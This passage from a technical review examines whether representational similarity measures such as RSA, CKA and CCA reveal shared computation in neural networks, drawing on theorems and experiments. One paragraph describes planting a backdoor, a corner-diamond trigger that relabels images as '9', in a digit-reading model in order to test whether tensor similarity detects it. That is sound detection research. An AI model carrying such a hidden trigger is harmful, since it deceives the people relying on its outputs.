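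2. Equilateral triangles in A therefore stay equilateral in B.
3. Take two equilateral triangles on either side of a shared edge. The midpoint between their outer corners is equally far from both corners and equally far from both ends of the edge. This remains true in B, so the point is still the midpoint.
4. A continuous function that preserves midpoints keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced. Among such functions, only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescalings keep equal distances equal.

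The theorem has conditions that real models may not meet. The points must come from a bounded, connected region with the full number of dimensions, and both arrangements must have the same number of dimensions. Real data often form clusters, so the region may not be connected. As shown earlier, moving one of two clusters further away can change the shape without changing any comparison, even in the pooled ranking. Rankings by cosine don't meet the condition of full dimension, because they are equivalent to rankings by distance between vectors of length 1, which all lie on the surface of a sphere.

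The points must also fill the region densely. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest distance from any place in the region to the nearest data point. Arias-Castro proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon$ for pooled rankings and at least as fast as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for within-anchor rankings. With $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, $\varepsilon$ shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes at least $2^d$ times as many points for pooled rankings and $4^d$ times as many for within-anchor rankings. In ten dimensions, these factors are about a thousand and a million. The true error may shrink faster, since Arias-Castro does not know whether his rates are the best possible. But for representations that fill hundreds of dimensions, the theorem guarantees little at any realistic sample size.

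Agreement on near neighbours alone gives a weaker guarantee. Terada and von Luxburg's *Local Ordinal Embedding* (2014) concludes that local orderings are enough in the large-sample limit, but Arias-Castro considers the argument incomplete. His own result requires all comparisons within neighbourhoods whose size grows faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, which is about 300 for 10,000 points. Mutual nearest-neighbour scores usually use only ten neighbours and ignore their order.

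All these results assume complete agreement, which trained models never reach. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) allows for errors but assumes that each comparison has its own independent chance of being wrong. That assumption suits human judgments better than it suits two networks, whose disagreements tend to involve the same few inputs.

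### Different rankings from the same computation

Many models turn their last representation into outputs by taking inner products. A language model, for instance, has a vector $f(x)$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$. The inner product $f(x) \cdot g(y)$ is the token's score, or logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Now choose any invertible matrix $M$, and replace $f$ with $Mf$ and $g$ with $M^{-\top}g$. Then

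$$(Mf(x)) \cdot (M^{-\top}g(y)) = f(x)^\top M^\top M^{-\top} g(y) = f(x) \cdot g(y),$$

so every output stays the same. The rankings may not. Let $M$ triple the first coordinate and leave the second alone, let the anchor's representation be $(0, 0)$, and take two other inputs, $p$ and $q$:

| | Original model | After applying $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and its distance from the anchor | (1, 0), distance 1 | (3, 0), distance 3 |
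| $q$ and its distance from the anchor | (0, 2), distance 2 | (0, 2), distance 2 |
| An output vector $g(y)$ | (6, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Logit of $y$ for $p$ | 6 | 6 |
| Logit of $y$ for $q$ | 2 | 2 |

The nearest neighbour changes from $p$ to $q$, although the model behaves as before. Cosine rankings can flip as well. With the anchor at $(1, 1)$, the point $(1, 3)$ is closer than $(1, 0)$ before the change, with cosines of 0.89 and 0.71 respectively. After the change, $(1, 0)$ is closer, with a cosine of 0.95 against 0.89. CCA would rate the two models as identical. They differ only in the scale of one coordinate, so it would be odd to say that they compute differently.

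#### How much freedom do the outputs leave?

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that if two models of this kind assign the same probabilities for all inputs, their last-layer representations are related by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires the vectors $f$ and $g$ to span the whole space, which takes more outputs than dimensions. GPT-2 can easily meet this condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions, but a classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer cannot. The question is still open for earlier layers.

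If the probabilities are only nearly the same, even this guarantee disappears. The paper constructs two classifiers whose classes we can picture around a circle. The inputs in each class point roughly towards that class's output vector. The second model arranges the classes in a different order, so that cats may be next to dogs in one model and next to lorries in the other. When the output vectors are long, both models put almost all the probability on the same class. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, then becomes very small, while the representations remain as different as before:

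| Length of the output vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation of the representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.037 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The paper found a similar rearrangement in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one training run, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the models' outputs were not close (the KL divergence between them was about 1.1). The models' last representation also had only two dimensions, which forces the classes into a ring. With hundreds of dimensions, a class can be close to many others at once.

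Improbable outputs have little effect on KL divergence. It barely changes if a model gives a cat photograph a one-in-a-million chance of being a lorry rather than a dog, yet that difference shows which class lies closer to the cats. The paper therefore defines another distance between models, based on how much the differences between their log-probabilities vary, which gives improbable outputs more influence. If two models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$ for $d$ dimensions. With two dimensions, the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, and the two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. The dissimilarity measure also ignores linear maps between representations, which can change similarity rankings, so even a tight bound would not ensure that the rankings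 match.

#### Hidden layers in the shape of an elephant

A hidden layer can have even more freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix and then by another. The hidden layer only has to keep the information the second matrix uses, and can otherwise arrange the inputs almost arbitrarily. In one example, the network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues chose a solution in which the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant, so the similarities between them reveal nothing about the hierarchy.

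They did the same with an ordinary nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits. They adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted class for any training image. A simpler change, which needs no optimisation, is to add a unit whose outgoing weights are all 0. The unit can respond to anything, and it affects every distance in its layer but none of the outputs.

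### The same rankings from different computations

Suppose model A represents only the colour of an object and model B only its shape. If the test images show only red balls and blue cubes, both models divide them into the same two groups, and their RDMs are identical. If we add equal numbers of blue balls and red cubes, the correlation between the RDMs falls to about 0. Unlike the untrained networks discussed earlier, each of these models has extracted a feature. Their RDMs matched at first because the two features always occurred together in the test images.

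Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this the mimic effect. They simulate two systems that transform the same inputs in very different ways. In one, the similarity of two objects depends on the distance between their features, and in the other it depends on the angle. They place birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles in an invented two-dimensional feature space. The systems' RDMs correlate strongly on birds and bicycles, where distances and angles happen to be correlated, but only weakly on dogs and aeroplanes, where they are not, although neither system has changed. Both pairs of categories contrast something animate with something inanimate, so a researcher could easily have chosen either. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object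 recognition*, similarly argues that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain.

#### The size of the initial weights

Training settings can also produce similarity between networks that do different things. A network that starts from small random weights has to adapt its hidden layer to the task. A very wide network that starts from large weights can learn the task while barely changing its hidden layer, which still reflects the similarities between the raw inputs.

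*Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons* (Grant, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) shows that the measured similarity of linear networks can depend on the size of their initial weights. Wide networks trained on two different tasks looked dissimilar if they started from small weights and similar if they started from large ones. Networks that had fully learned the same task could also look similar or different, depending on the size of their initial weights. A comparison that ignores initial weight size may therefore reflect how the networks started rather than what they learned.

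#### Specialised and mixed units

Rotating a model's space does not change rankings by distance or cosine, so these rankings cannot show which units respond to which inputs. Suppose one unit responds only to cats and another only to dogs, so that a cat has the vector $(1, 0)$ and a dog has $(0, 1)$. Rotating by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Both units now respond to both animals, but the distance between the vectors is the same.

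Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced such a difference by training. They trained 20 networks to recognise digits in the usual way and 20 with an extra objective that pushed each unit to specialise in one digit. Accuracy was about 98.5% either way. They then scored each group's similarity to the ordinary networks:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
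|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how the units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the first three differences is statistically significant. Yet the specialised networks relied on more separate pathways for each digit, and they recognised heavily blurred digits less often (28% against 32%). The difference in behaviour is small, so the experiment mainly shows that networks can organise their units differently without visibly changing the similarity scores. That matters to anyone who wants to know which units do what, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to use the vectors.

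#### Matching on familiar data only

The networks in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, were two-layer transformers with an ordinary training objective. They were trained to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this mainly in its second attention layer, by comparing two sets of vectors called keys and queries.

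Friedman and colleagues compared networks of the same width that differed only in their random initialization. As the width rose from 16 to 256, the CKA between the networks' keys and queries increased, but the networks made the same prediction less often on sequences with deeper nesting than in training. Judging by CKA alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the widest networks behaved most alike on these sequences.

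The study trained only three networks of each width, did not test within-anchor rankings, and got different results with other similarity measures. The output of a later part of the second layer followed the behaviour more closely than the keys and queries did, so the comparison may have missed the part of the network that mattered most for deep nesting, and nobody knows in advance which part that is in an unfamiliar network.

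### Tests that look beyond the rankings

#### Swapping activations

If two models use their representations in the same way, part of one model's internal state should still work when copied into the other. *Model Alignment Search* (Satchel Grant, 2025) tests this. For each model, the method learns a rotation that gathers whatever affects behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies these coordinates from one model to the other mid-task and checks whether the second model carries on as the first would have. In the main task, a model is shown between 1 and 20 objects and must then give the same number of responses. If a model that was shown three objects receives these coordinates from one that was shown eight, it should respond eight times.

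The swaps disagreed with RSA in both directions:

- Between recurrent networks that differed only in their random start, swaps worked well at the input embeddings, although Spearman RSA was low there. With Pearson correlation, the RSA score was close to its maximum, so the low value came partly from the use of ranks. These networks have only seven kinds of token and hence only 21 distances between different tokens, so a few near-ties could reorder much of the list.
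- Between recurrent networks and transformers, RSA and CKA for the hidden states were fairly high, but swaps mostly failed. Earlier work explains why. The recurrent networks keep a running count, while the transformers work out the number again at every step from the whole sequence. Changing one hidden state therefore does not change the transformer's count.

The second result is a direct example of similar geometry with different computation. But a failed swap does not always mean that two models work differently, because the method tries only rotations and uniform rescaling. If one model stores the count on a stretched or curved scale, the swap could fail even though both models count.

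An older test, stitching, replaces the whole hidden state of one model with a transformed version of the other's. It succeeded almost perfectly even when the transformation passed on only two dimensions, whereas the new method needed at least four. Grant argues that stitching is too easy to pass because the transformation can draw on information that the first model never uses and needs to produce only one state that works for each behaviour.

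Most of Grant's experiments involve small networks and number tasks, but one uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to be either toxic or harmless. Swaps between two toxic versions worked better than swaps between a toxic and a harmless one. Swaps between two harmless versions did not work significantly better than these mixed swaps, so the test would be hard to use to certify a model as harmless. The method also requires control over the activations of both systems, which rules out most brains. A variant trains on recordings from one of the two systems instead, but confirming that the result affects behaviour still requires intervening in that system.

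#### Matching learned features

Researchers can also ask whether two models contain the same features. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) use new or existing sparse autoencoders to split the activations of each of two language models into thousands of features. They run the same text through both models and pair each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity is most correlated with it. They then treat the features as points and use RSA and a version of CCA to test whether the paired features are arranged the same way in both models.

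The features were arranged much more similarly in the two models than when features were paired at random, especially in the middle layers. The same was true within groups of related features, such as those for emotions. This is evidence that the models share some concepts and the relations between them, which comparing inputs cannot show directly.

The result applies only to features that have a good match. Lan and colleagues drop feature pairs that respond mainly to punctuation or spaces and pairs that share none of their strongest words, which raises the scores considerably. A high score for the remaining pairs does not show what share of their features the models have in common. Two autoencoders can also find partly different features, so a match may be missing because of the autoencoders rather than the models. Even a perfect match would not show how each model computes or uses the features.

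#### Comparing processing steps

Two models can reach the same final representation through different intermediate steps. For example, one might separate objects first by shape and then by colour, while the other does the reverse. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) look for such differences by using information imbalance to compare four large vision models layer by layer on 10,000 images.

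Layers at a similar relative depth usually predicted each other's neighbours best. In the early layers of all four models, nearly half of an image's ten nearest neighbours matched it in a simple property such as colour, texture or the number of edges, compared with 15% by chance. Later layers mostly grouped images by what they showed. The steps in between differed:

- In the two models trained as classifiers, ViT and ConvNeXt, the late layers lost much of the information about simple properties. DINOv2 kept it, and so did iGPT, which learned to predict the next pixel.
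- ConvNeXt's neighbourhoods changed abruptly from layer to layer, while those of the other models changed smoothly.
- iGPT grouped images by subject in its middle layers but no longer did so at the end, which suits a model whose task is to predict pixels.

If we compared only the best-matching layers, we would miss all of this. But the method still compares representations, one stage at a time. It can show that two models pass through different stages, which is good evidence that they compute differently. If the stages match, the operations between them may still differ. The four models also differ in architecture, size and training objective, so we cannot tell from the main comparison which of these causes a given difference.

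#### Comparing weights

All these tests depend on a choice of inputs. *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a LessWrong post, describes tensor similarity, which avoids this by comparing the weights. The method works for tensor networks, in which every operation is a multiplication or an addition. Such a model can be written as one large table of coefficients, and tensor similarity is the cosine between two such tables. Changes that cancel inside the network, such as reordering its units or applying the matrix $M$ from the earlier example, don't change the table. The score closely matches how similar the two models' outputs are, on average, on random Gaussian inputs.

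In one test, the researchers trained a model to read house numbers, then trained it further on images that were labeled "9" if they had a black diamond in the corner. The model's outputs on clean images hardly changed, but tensor similarity showed a clear break when the model learned this backdoor, without using any images that contained the diamond. In another test, they stopped training a model on the digit 9, and tensor similarity showed that the model returned to roughly the state it was in before it learned that digit.

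Tensor similarity does not apply to most current models, because standard transformers are not tensor networks. A commenter on the post adds that, for a language model, much of the measured difference could come from behaviour on random strings that nobody would type. The researchers reply that they want to detect such differences, and that the method can also give more weight to realistic inputs. Tensor similarity also ignores how two models compute their outputs, because everything inside the network cancels, and this limits its use for questions about shared computation. A linear network whose hidden layer forms the shape of an elephant would get a perfect score against an ordinary one that computes the same function.

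### Why geometry may still be informative

Similarity measures can be defended without claiming that geometry reveals the whole computation. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) connects geometry to what other parts of a system can read out. For each of many possible tasks, the best linear readout is trained once on model A's vectors and once on model B's. Measures such as CKA and CCA equal the average agreement between the two sets of readouts, and the Procrustes distance limits how far apart the readouts can be. Geometry therefore has a practical meaning even if nothing else is known about the models.

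This also suggests choosing a measure based on how the representation will be used. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that the changes a measure ignores imply a particular kind of predictor that will use the representation. If the next stage can apply any linear map, stretching an axis is harmless, and a resulting drop in the rank score is misleading. If the next stage looks up nearest neighbours, as a search system does, the same stretch changes the results, so the drop reflects a difference that matters for that use.

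Another reply is that the elephants are possible but unlikely. Braun and colleagues asked which of their solutions best withstand small random errors in the weights. Errors in the second layer's weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer's weights do more damage when the second layer's weights are large. In their linear networks, with suitably scaled noise, the expected damage is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared second-layer weights, plus a constant.

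This removes most of the freedom to stretch. Suppose one hidden unit contributes $a$ to the sum through its activations and $b$ through its outgoing weights. Multiplying the activations by $m$ and dividing the weights by $m$ leaves the output unchanged but makes the contribution $m^2a + b/m^2$. With $a = b = 1$, it is 2 for $m = 1$ and about 9.1 for $m = 3$. Braun and colleagues prove that, for the whole network, all the most robust solutions have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Two such networks that learned the same task from the same data would therefore have identical similarity rankings.

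Neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data has this effect. A preference for small weights does, but it produces a somewhat different geometry, so two networks can still differ if training favoured robustness in one and small weights in the other.

Ordinary training often seems to favour solutions with small weights, which may be why separately trained networks resemble each other as much as they do. Braun and colleagues think that researchers have to justify assuming this tendency in each case. In their experiments, they took nonlinear networks trained from small initial weights and added idle units, duplicated existing units or rescaled them, without changing any output. When they then added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, though duplication had a smaller effect than the other changes. This suggests a partial check,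 since a network that is unusually sensitive to such noise may have a geometry that depends little on its task.
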